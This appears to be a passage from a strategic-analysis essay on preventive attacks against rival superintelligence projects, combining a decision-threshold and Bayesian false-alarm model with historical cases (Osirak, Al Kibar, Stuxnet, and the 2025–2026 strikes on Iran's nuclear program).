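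The formula also helps explain Debs and Monteiro's counterintuitive finding that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. In a simplified version of their game, the attacker sees no evidence. In the stable outcome, the rival builds just often enough to leave the attacker undecided, so the probability that the rival is building equals the threshold. For the calm government, that threshold is 40 percent, so 60 percent of strikes hit a state that is building nothing. If strikes were certain to work, the threshold would fall to 20 percent, and 80 percent of strikes would hit such a state. Strikes would also become rarer, because a smaller risk of attack would be enough to deter the rival.

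*Superintelligence Strategy* advises leaving AI projects open to sabotage, which would keep q high. In the simplified game, fewer states would then build the dangerous system and there would be fewer attacks, as MAIM's proponents hope, but a larger share of those attacks would be mistakes.

### What a warning is worth

In practice, governments have some evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability with new evidence, shows how much a warning should change their estimates.

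In a hypothetical set of 1,000 large foreign computing projects that look much the same from outside, 20 are secret attempts at superintelligence. An intelligence indicator flags 90 percent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones, so it flags 18 of the 20 dangerous projects and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged projects, or 27 percent, are dangerous. Although the indicator is fairly accurate, most of its alarms are false because dangerous projects are so rare.

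The calm government attacks only if it sees at least a 40 percent chance that the rival project is dangerous, so it holds back after such a warning. The alarmed government needs only a 4 percent chance, so it attacks, and 73 percent of the time the project is not dangerous. Since its strikes work only half the time, only about 13 percent of them stop a dangerous project. Attacking is still sensible given its beliefs, because it thinks the loss from a dangerous project would be so great.

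A second, independent indicator of the same quality raises the probability that a flagged project is dangerous from 27 to 87 percent, because it flags about 16 of the 18 dangerous projects still under suspicion but only two or three of the 49 harmless ones. The improvement is much smaller if the two indicators sometimes rest on the same source.

| Evidence | Chance that the project is dangerous | Calm government (needs 40%) | Alarmed government (needs 4%) |
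|---|---|---|---|
| No indicator yet | 2% | Waits | Waits |
| One indicator | 27% | Waits | Attacks |
| Two independent indicators | 87% | Attacks | Attacks |
| Two indicators, where the second merely repeats the first half the time | Just under 40% | Waits | Attacks |
| Two indicators that always share a source | 27% | Waits | Attacks |

The table assumes that the governments know about the overlap. If two agencies rely on the same informant without realizing it, their reports will look like independent confirmation. The calm government will then be 87 percent sure when it should be 27 percent sure, and it will attack. On average, such a strike causes it a loss of 20 and prevents a loss of about 13, so it ends up worse off by its own standards. Even if the second indicator repeats the first only a tenth of the time, the correct probability is about 70 percent instead of 87. The designers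 of nuclear early-warning systems faced the same problem and tried to solve it by using sensors that work on different physical principles.

The formula compares striking now with never striking, but the alarmed government could also wait for a second independent indicator and attack only if that one is positive too. If waiting has no downside, this is slightly better for the government than attacking at once, and the share of its strikes that are mistakes falls from 73 to 13 percent. But if the delay lowers the chance of a successful strike even from 50 to 49 percent, attacking at once is better. A government that thinks it will soon lose its chance to strike therefore has reason to act on evidence it knows is poor.

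### Preventive attack in the AI race

Burdette and Demelash of RAND use scenarios and four variables to apply ideas about preventive war to AGI. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version of their paper, lists the variables in a passage that Clark quotes: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, their costs, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Effectiveness and cost correspond to q and C. The size of the shift and the chance of conflict both help determine L, because a powerful rival does little harm if it never uses its power. The probability that the shift is under way, p, would belong to the first variable.

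They think war is unlikely overall, but most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect this to happen quickly and the first country to keep its lead. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has less reason to fear that it will never catch up. To attack, leaders who expect the worst must also believe that force can prevent it without starting a general war that would be just as bad. When both countries have nuclear weapons, leaders would find it hard to believe all of this, so the low estimate is plausible.

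*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that the risk is significant. The main danger in its account is that there is no way to promise not to misuse a superintelligence. The disagreement is probably more about how large and sudden the shift in power would be than about the theory.

Burdette and Demelash suggest building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers to make attacks harder, if AGI turns out to depend on very large ones. This is nearly the opposite of the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If q were cut from 0.5 to 0.1 in the earlier example, the calm government would never have reason to strike. The alarmed government's threshold would rise from 4 to 20 percent, but it would still attack on a single warning.

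RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AI race as a game, starting with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Each country does better by working against the other, whatever the other does, so the result is mutual sabotage, even though both would gain from cooperating and cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, makes the rivalry less stable, but cooperation can become possible if the model includes dangers to both countries, such as AI that escapes control.

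The sabotage result is less informative than it sounds, because assuming a prisoner's dilemma already means assuming that both sides will choose the hostile option. The result applies to Washington and Beijing only if they face those payoffs, and that requires evidence. For example, sabotage might not be worthwhile if it exposed the saboteur to serious retaliation.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give each country two choices, to develop AGI at a normal pace or to speed up by putting less effort into reducing risks. Neither country can attack, and both have the same information about the benefits and dangers. The model can therefore help explain why countries race, but not why one might strike another by mistake.

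### The numbers the models need

No model can supply the values of p and L. The 2 percent starting probability in the example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The same warning would imply only an 8 percent chance of danger if 0.5 percent of the projects were dangerous, and a 67 percent chance if 10 percent were. Analysts can at least count the countries that have tried to build nuclear weapons, but they have no comparable record of secret superintelligence projects from which to estimate how common they are or how often an indicator would detect one.

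Better measurement of AI would help only partly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect parties to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, so that both sides overrated their chances.

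Estimates of L differ even more. Fearon, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power disarm another, while Barnett and Scher expect superintelligence built soon to escape human control. The decision to attack depends on the attacker's own estimate. IAPS expects China to have a fairly accurate view of American superintelligence, because American AI projects are probably not secure enough to keep Chinese intelligence out. But it also says that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could underestimate L until it was too late to act.

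L can also be so large that the threshold stops being useful. If a government estimated L at a million, with C still at 20 and q at 0.5, a 1 in 25,000 chance that a project was dangerous would justify an attack. Almost any large data center would qualify, including those of allies. If the government feared that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, its own country's data centers would qualify too.

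## Osirak, Al Kibar and Stuxnet

The strike threshold depends partly on q, the chance that an attack would stop the program. For nuclear weapons, there is at least some history for judging q. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and the Stuxnet worm damaged an enrichment plant in Iran around 2009.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Reactors make plutonium inside their fuel, and a separate chemical plant has to extract it. Enrichment plants, which mostly use centrifuges, concentrate the rare form of uranium that bombs need. A government that loses one route can try the other, as Iraq did.

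### Osirak, 1981

Israel had good reason to suspect that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids it to build them, but in the mid-1970s it asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a water-cooled research reactor much less suited to making plutonium. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) quotes Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly calling the purchase the first actual step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

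Saddam seems to have meant it. After the 2003 invasion, American forces captured millions of Iraqi state records, including the transcript of a March 1979 meeting described in FPRI's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011). *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) argues that he wanted nuclear weapons mainly for offensive purposes. He thought that if Iraq and Israel could deter each other from using nuclear weapons, he could fight Israel in a long and bloody conventional war.

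Israel was much further off about Iraq's progress toward a bomb. An intelligence report warned the cabinet that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small nuclear weapons within a year, according to Time's *Attack*. After the raid, the Israeli government announced that Iraq was already producing bombs at Osirak, according to Country Studies, but the reactor had never run. CIA analysts wrote in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that Iraq's program was still rudimentary a few months before the attack, and that Pakistan's was much more advanced.

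Experts also disagreed about how much plutonium Osirak could have made once it was running. Reiter collects most of the estimates below. The last column assumes 5 kilograms per bomb, which is enough only for a very sophisticated design, so Iraq would probably have needed longer.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make enough for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Research Service, 1981 | – | 10 to 30 years |
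| CIA, 1983, using only spare positions in the core | About 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | About 2 kg | 2½ years |
| French government | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli government | About 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| CIA, 1983, with a blanket of uranium around the core | Up to 10 kg | 6 months |

The CIA's two figures differ tenfold because they are based on different amounts of cheating. Iraq could have made plutonium quickly only by surrounding the core with extra uranium, and the CIA strongly doubted that Iraq could do this without French technicians or international inspectors noticing. Reiter cites an estimate that a single bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Iraq would also have needed perhaps six loads of French fuel instead of the usual three or four, and France could have stopped the deliveries.

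Reiter probably has the stronger argument, because it is easier to hide work in a building that nobody inspects than in a reactor full of foreign technicians. Inspectors can still be fooled or kept out, though. Iraq shut them out for a few months in 1980, saying that an Iranian air raid had made the plant unsafe. Later in the decade, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Tuwaitha, the research center where Osirak had stood, and missed secret weapons work in other buildings there.

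Israel may also have lacked some reassuring information. France had told the United States about secret measures that would make the reactor and its fuel harder to use for weapons, such as irradiating the bomb-grade uranium before delivery so that it would be dangerous to handle. It is unclear whether anyone told the Israelis, according to the National Security Archive's introduction to declassified American documents, republished as Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021).

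Israel tried sabotage before bombing. In April 1979 its agents blew up reactor parts awaiting shipment in the French port of La Seyne-sur-Mer (Fields 2025, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*). The explosion only damaged the core, and France and Iraq continued the project. Prime Minister Menachem Begin then favored an air strike, but his cabinet was divided. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* reports that opponents feared even a successful raid would only postpone the problem. The heads of military intelligence and of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, also opposed the strike.

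Begin argued that Israel had to bomb the reactor before it started up, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruins in 1982, disputed this. Correct or not, belief in the danger made it seem risky to wait for better evidence.

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak for less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. They wrecked the containment building and the control room, though the CIA found that many underground components had suffered little or no damage. Iraq also kept about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that France had already delivered, roughly half of what a simple bomb would need. Iraq did not have to run a reactor to get this uranium.

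Twelve days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The vote was unanimous, with the United States in favor. The resolution said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under international safeguards. It also noted that the IAEA considered Iraq's safeguards satisfactory. But it imposed no sanctions, and the damage to Israel was slight. The United States held back some fighter jets for a few months. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021) quotes Secretary of State Alexander Haig's plan to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". Iraq, then at war with Iran, did not strike back.

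### Whether the raid on Osirak worked

Western governments and commentators came to admire the raid, especially after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and the United States went to war with it. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during that war, thanked the pilots for making his job easier. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* describes how opinion swung from near-universal condemnation to praise, then began to swing back. Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots, was still claiming in a June 2025 article that they had "eliminated Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions". The Libertarian Institute's *Lessons Unlearned from Israel's Bombing of Iraq's Osirak Reactor* (2025) disputes his article.

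Yadlin's claim is wrong. Iraq spent the next ten years trying to build a bomb. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel. Jafar advised him to keep Iraq in the NPT and use its membership as cover, since inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. According to Reiter, the KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their plants, hide the plants' heat from satellites and build walls that would blow away in an explosion, so that they could repair the rest quickly.

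It is harder to know whether Iraq would have done all this without the attack. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". Iraqi scientists had been learning skills that might one day be useful for a bomb, but their efforts were "both directionless and disorganized", as quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Saddam had not given them a proper organization or budget. The raid embarrassed him into paying attention, and ambitious scientists used the opportunity to persuade him to back a weapons program.

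The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* argues that Osirak was never going to produce the material for Iraq's bomb. According to the brief, Iraq wanted the reactor for the know-how, which would be useful if it later acquired a better reactor that nobody inspected. So Israel was right to see Osirak as part of a path to the bomb, but Iraq was much earlier on that path than Israel thought.

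The best-known figures for the program's growth are 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid, and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. They deserve less trust than they usually get. Reiter's footnote attributes them to Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, and to Jafar's memoir. Hussein Kamal, a son-in-law of Saddam's who ran weapons programs and later defected, called Hamza a "professional liar", and a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza concluded that Hamza exaggerated. Reiter doesn't date the figures or explain whether the money is an annual budget or a total. He also describes the growth as about fifteenfold, while the numbers imply 17 times as many people and 25 times as much money. The program certainly grew a great deal, but the ratio is too unreliable to support an argument.

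Hamza's account also complicates the opposing argument. Reiter relies on him for the claim that in December 1979, eighteen months before the raid, Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. If that is true, the raid at most enlarged an existing program. Imad Khadduri, another former Iraqi scientist, insists that the weapons program began only after the attack, but Reiter thinks he overstates this. Saddam may well have wanted a bomb and talked about one before 1981 without giving anyone the means to make it.

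Jeremy Tamsett (2004), whose article Reiter sets out to rebut, makes the strongest case for the raid. He concedes that Saddam kept trying to build a bomb, but argues that Israel took away the plutonium route and forced Iraq into enrichment, which was harder. Iraq ran into repeated engineering problems and still had no bomb when the United States attacked in January 1991, almost ten years after the raid. The delay was long enough for inspectors to dismantle the program after that war, before Iraq could finish a weapon.

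Braut-Hegghammer accepts part of this argument, but calls the raid's effects mixed because it pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Reiter accepts less of it, noting that Tamsett assumes Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate, and takes little account of the inspectors. He also points out that in 1991 the Iraqis had still not solved several problems that any bomb would have posed, such as shaping the explosives that compress the core. By his reasoning, Iraq would not have had a bomb in 1991 even without the raid.

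After invading Kuwait, Iraq started a crash program to make a single bomb from the uranium it had under safeguards, including the French fuel that survived the raid. Some UN inspectors thought it might have succeeded by mid-1991. Reiter doubts this because the Iraqis had not yet built the centrifuges they needed. Their main enrichment effort was further from success, with one working centrifuge in August 1990 and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected it to produce enough uranium for a first bomb in 1993 or 1994. Fields estimates that Iraq would likely have gained a weapons capability in the mid-to-late 1990s.

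The raid, prompted by an exaggerated fear, clearly made the program harder to see and helped lead the CIA to miss it. In June 1983, nearly two years after Saddam had put Jafar back to work, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". There may not have been much to find yet, since Fields describes progress until 1987 as fitful. But the CIA was also still thinking mainly about reactors, while Iraq was turning to enrichment. The agency expected that Iraq could not produce material for a weapon before the 1990s, and then only if it bought a large reactor from abroad.

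The claim that Israel's raid on Osirak delayed an Iraqi bomb by a decade looks weak. There is better support for the view that the raid brought the bomb closer, but this view depends on guesses about what Saddam would have done if the reactor had survived, with eight years of war with Iran to motivate him.

### Al Kibar, 2007

In the spring of 2007 the Mossad showed American officials photographs from inside a large, windowless building at Al Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria near the Euphrates. The pictures showed a gas-graphite reactor that Syria was secretly building, much like the one North Korea had used to make plutonium for its bombs.

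American intelligence officials told reporters in April 2008 that, based on this and their own evidence, they had high confidence that the building held a reactor and that North Korea had helped build it. They had only low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. The reactor had no power lines and was badly suited to research, so a bomb was the obvious purpose. But the officials had not found a plant to extract the plutonium or any work on a warhead, both of which a bomb would also require.

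Because of that gap, President George W. Bush declined to bomb the reactor. In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), he recalls that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked him to do so. Bush answered that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would say that it had a weapons program. Four years earlier he had invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. He proposed instead to expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it, while keeping the threat of force in reserve.

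Olmert thought Syria would use diplomacy to stall until the reactor was running. On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed it. The Israeli and American governments had largely the same evidence, and neither doubted that the site was a reactor. They differed over how much a Syrian bomb would harm them and how long they could safely wait. Syria borders Israel and is thousands of miles from the United States. In the strike threshold, Olmert's L was larger than Bush's, so he needed less proof.

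The raid destroyed the whole reactor, and Syria had no other that could make plutonium in quantity. Israel did not admit responsibility until March 2018. Many analysts think its silence helped President Bashar al-Assad avoid a war, because nobody was publicly challenging him to retaliate. Assad claimed the bombs had hit a disused military building. Within weeks his government had demolished the ruins, and it then put up a new building over them.

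Syria let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, and Syria refused to let them return. In May 2011 the IAEA reported that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency's board referred Syria to the Security Council the next month, but the council took no action. In September 2025, after Assad's fall, the IAEA reported that it had also found processed uranium at one of three other sites it suspected were connected to the reactor.

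So Israel was right about the building, but the American officials' doubts about the weapons program were also reasonable, because nobody has publicly shown that Syria had a plant to extract plutonium or a design for a bomb. A country with good intelligence about one project can also miss another. The BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* notes that Israeli intelligence failed to detect Libya's nuclear weapons program, which the United States and Britain ended in 2003.

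There is no sign that Syria tried to rebuild. It had depended on North Korea for the design and probably for many of the parts, and its suppliers could no longer count on secrecy. It also had to expect another raid. From 2011 Assad was fighting a civil war, and in 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured the area around the site.

Syria fits a pattern that Braut-Hegghammer proposes as a hypothesis in her Belfer Center brief. A strike can end the efforts of states with very little nuclear infrastructure, because they may find rebuilding too expensive and suppliers hard to find. Strikes on states partway to making their own nuclear fuel have mixed results. States that have already mastered the process can rebuild quickly, and a strike may convince a divided leadership that it needs a bomb. Iraq in 1981 fits the pattern less well, since its program was also young, but it had oil money,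 trained scientists and companies in West Germany and elsewhere willing to sell to it.

### Stuxnet, about 2009–2010

The people behind Stuxnet knew their target existed because IAEA inspectors regularly visited the enrichment plant at Natanz and published how many centrifuges Iran had installed and how much uranium it had enriched. They also knew the plant's equipment in great detail, or the worm could not have worked. Iran's purpose in enriching uranium was less certain, and in 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in 2003. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together. Neither government has officially acknowledged this.

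The worm escaped from the plant. A security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010, and within months researchers had found it on about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, although it harmed almost none of them.

Iran has never published a count of the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet. The usual estimate comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), by David Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. It is based on inspectors' reports, which implied that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of those installed, in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran's centrifuges were an old, fragile design that broke often, so some would have failed anyway, but Albright and his colleagues thought ordinary wear could not explain so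 many failures. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said in November 2010 that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka examined output at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and found little sign of harm. Enrichment grew while Stuxnet was supposedly damaging the plant. By the IAEA's figures, Natanz made roughly 900 kilograms of low-enriched uranium (weighed as uranium hexafluoride gas) in the year to autumn 2009 and about 1,400 in the year after. Barzashka judged the evidence for the worm's impact circumstantial and thought it might even have helped Iran in the end, by alerting it to weaknesses in its computers and plant.

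Both findings can be true, because thousands of installed centrifuges at Natanz were not yet enriching anything, and Iran got more out of those that were. The number in use fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in early 2010. If the missing machines had run as well as the others, they would have added about 30 percent to output, or three to four months' production over a year. This estimate is rough, because Iran might have added more machines in the meantime without the worm, and some of the missing ones might have been idle for ordinary reasons. Sanger reported that officials in the Obama administration believed they had delayed Iran by eighteen months to two years, but outside experts were more skeptical. The officials could have been counting time that Iran lost in confusion, which production figures would not show, but they also had an interest in believing the operation had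 worked well.

Iran recovered from Stuxnet, replacing the broken machines and tightening its computer security. In February 2010 it began enriching some uranium to 20 percent, much closer to bomb grade than before, and by late 2013 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, some of them in a second plant inside a mountain. It may also have retaliated. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians with cyberattacks on dozens of banks, in a campaign that began in late 2011. The expansion and the cyberattacks may not have been responses to Stuxnet, since Iran was already planning more centrifuges and was under heavy sanctions.

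Jon Lindsay (2013) argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* that sabotaging an unfamiliar industrial plant took years of preparation, expert engineers and excellent intelligence, which only a few governments can manage. He uses the case to dispute the popular idea that cyberweapons let the weak attack the strong with few resources. The worm also had to stay hidden to keep working. If it had broken everything at once, Iran would have looked for a saboteur, so the attackers had to accept slow damage that looked like bad luck. They got a temporary effect at a low risk of war. Lindsay thinks such operations appeal to states mainly when both sides are already deterred from doing anything worse.

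Stuxnet is the closest precedent for the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect against AI projects, and it is not very encouraging for them. It supports Mueller's point that attacks small enough to conceal may do limited damage. It also did nothing to deter Iran while it remained secret, because the Iranians thought they had an engineering problem.

### Why the three programs fared so differently

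| | Osirak | Al Kibar | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could see beforehand | A declared and inspected reactor | Nothing, until Israel obtained photographs | A declared and inspected plant |
| Whether the attacker admitted it | Yes, the next day | Not for over ten years | Never officially |
| How far the program depended on the target | Heavily for plutonium, not at all for enrichment | Almost entirely | Heavily on the plant, but not on any one machine |
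| Who could rebuild it | France for the reactor; Iraqi scientists, with foreign equipment, for enrichment | Probably only North Korea | Iran itself |
| What followed | A larger, secret program | No known attempt to rebuild | More centrifuges |

The outcomes depended less on the amount of destruction than on whether the country had people who could continue by another route. Israel wrecked both reactors, yet Iraq went on to build a bigger program while Syria apparently gave up. Most of Iraq's nuclear scientists were still available after the strike on Osirak. Syria had apparently bought its program from abroad and had little to fall back on once its reactor was destroyed.

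Syria's secrecy made Al Kibar a better target. Syria could not complain much about losing a reactor it denied having, and spreading the work over more sites would have made discovery more likely. In Iraq, the raid drove the work into hiding. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the American inspectors who searched Iraq after 2003, who also concluded that losing the reactor pushed the Iraqis toward clandestine enrichment. Israel's public announcement in 1981 probably made this worse, because Saddam had to respond to an open humiliation, whereas Assad could pretend the strike on Al Kibar had not happened.

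Other governments also learned from Osirak. In a 2004 thesis excerpted by History News Network, Peter Ford called the raid a one-time benefit for Israel because later targets would be dispersed and hardened. Iran's enrichment program, which Israel and the United States bombed in 2025, included a plant under a mountain.

A leading AI company with several data centers and its own engineers looks more like Iran in 2010 than Syria in 2007. Its weak point is chips, which it usually cannot make itself, whereas Iran could make its own centrifuges.

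### What would have happened otherwise

Estimating how long an attack delayed a program requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the attack. For Osirak, Al Kibar and Stuxnet, that comparison depends on events that had little to do with the attacks.

Tamsett's defense of the Osirak raid depends on the 1991 war, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981. If Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait, he would quite possibly have had a bomb before 2000, and historians would now describe the raid as the blunder that got him started. If Israel had never attacked and Saddam had invaded Kuwait anyway, the war might have ended a smaller program just as thoroughly.

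The effect of the Al Kibar raid is just as hard to judge. If Israel had not bombed the reactor, American pressure might have closed it, or Syria might have failed to extract any plutonium. The reactor might also have been running, with radioactive fuel inside, when the Islamic State arrived in 2014. That last possibility makes the raid look wise, but nobody ordered it for that reason. Judging Stuxnet's effect requires knowing how fast Natanz would have grown without it, and Iran's centrifuges were so unreliable that its own engineers may not have known.

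Three cases also can't show how often such attacks succeed. Historians know about these because they were dramatic or, with Stuxnet, because someone found the worm. Quieter sabotage may never have become public. According to Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, Braut-Hegghammer herself thought Iraq's circumstances were too unusual to predict what would follow an attack on another country. The cases are better evidence that a government can destroy its target without losses and still face a more determined enemy that it can no longer monitor.

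## The attacks on Iran's nuclear program in 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. These attacks were much larger than the raids on Osirak and Al Kibar, and they hit a country that could already enrich uranium by itself. International inspectors were monitoring the program until the bombing started, so outsiders know fairly well what Iran had then but much less about what it has now.

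### Whether Iran was building a bomb

In March 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that US intelligence judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003 (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI*, 2025). She also said that Iran had more enriched uranium than any state without nuclear weapons had ever had, and that Iranians were discussing the bomb more openly in public. The written assessment, which Tollast quotes in *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb* (2025), adds that pressure on Khamenei had probably grown.

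Israel reached a more alarming conclusion than the United States from largely the same information. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reconstructs the disagreement from leaks and press reports. By March 2024 both countries reportedly knew of Iranian computer modeling, explosives tests and neutron experiments that could shorten the time needed to build a bomb. In early 2025 they reportedly detected a team of scientists looking for a cruder bomb design that could be built faster. American analysts wanted more conclusive signs that Iran was making a weapon, while Israeli analysts treated the research itself as the warning, especially after failing to foresee Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023.

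The American and Israeli estimates were also for different things. American agencies thought Iran would need one or two weeks to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and at least three months to turn it into a deliverable weapon. The Mossad thought Iran could have a crude device in 15 days.

Both readings of the research could be right, because a government can shorten the path to a bomb without deciding to build one. Israel worried that by the time Iran decided, it might be too late for anyone to react. This worry applied less to enrichment than to the later steps. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* points out that IAEA inspectors regularly visited the enrichment plants and would have noticed a move to weapons-grade uranium. But Iran would probably have assembled the weapon at secret sites.

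Israel never publicly showed that Iran had decided to build a bomb. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the attack, he said Iran could produce a weapon within months or a year, which is a claim about Iran's ability. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days later. President Donald Trump said Gabbard was "wrong" in her judgment, but the United States joined the attack without presenting any intelligence that contradicted her.

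### The strikes of June 2025

Israel first attacked Natanz, the plant that Stuxnet had damaged, on June 13. It destroyed a small pilot plant above ground and the building that supplied the complex with electricity. The underground halls held 102 of Iran's 126 cascades (groups of centrifuges connected in series). A sudden loss of power can wreck spinning centrifuges, so Israel may have done a lot of damage there without breaking through the roof. Later that day, it bombed buildings at Isfahan where Iran turned uranium into gas for the centrifuges and had equipment for making uranium metal, the form a bomb needs. Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists during the twelve-day war.

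Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, was the more dangerous site. It had only 16 centrifuge cascades, but in the last quarter before the war it made 166 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, compared with 19 kilograms at the Natanz pilot plant. The Arms Control Association takes Israel's failure to attack Fordow as a sign that Israel was not acting on an imminent threat. This is weak evidence, because Israel had no bomb that could destroy the plant and would have had to start elsewhere even if the threat had been imminent.

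The United States did have such a bomb, and on June 22, Iranian time, its B-2 aircraft dropped twelve of the 30,000-pound weapons on Fordow and two on Natanz. A submarine fired about two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran stored enriched uranium in tunnels. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, reportedly told senators that these tunnels were too deep for even the largest bombs. The missiles seem to have been meant to block the entrances.

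Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the war. It also attacked an American air base in Qatar, but warned Washington first, and a ceasefire followed.

### The dispute over the damage

Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's program. Within days, CNN reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had estimated in a classified assessment that the strikes set the program back by perhaps a few months. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects the main estimates.

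| Who made the estimate | Setback | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, leaked | "Maybe a few months" | The program as a whole |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Months | Time to restart some enrichment |
| Pentagon, July 2 | One to two years | Unclear |
| Gabbard | Years | Time to rebuild Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Many years | Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |

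According to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, CIA director John Ratcliffe reportedly shared the Israeli view. The paper attributes much of the confusion to people answering different questions. Iran would need years to replace more than a hundred cascades, but it could make material for one bomb with far fewer, so Grossi's estimate of months and Gabbard's estimate of years are compatible.

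The Israeli commission's claim is harder to reconcile with the DIA's, because both were about Iran's ability to build a bomb. Israeli officials thought the enriched uranium was buried under Isfahan and Fordow, where Iran couldn't use it, while the DIA thought it had survived. Israel had agents in Iran, and American analysts may have relied more on satellite images and seismic readings. The Israelis also reportedly expected Iran to abandon the bombed sites and start again elsewhere, whereas the Americans expected Iran to repair them.

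The DIA wrote its assessment within days of the strikes, had low confidence in it, and expected to revise it. It was probably wrong about the centrifuges, which officials told CNN were largely intact. Grossi considered it extremely unlikely that any had survived at the three sites, because centrifuges are so sensitive to vibration. More than a year later, satellite images still showed no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment. "Obliterated" was thus a reasonable description of the known enrichment plants, but not of Iran's ability to make a bomb.

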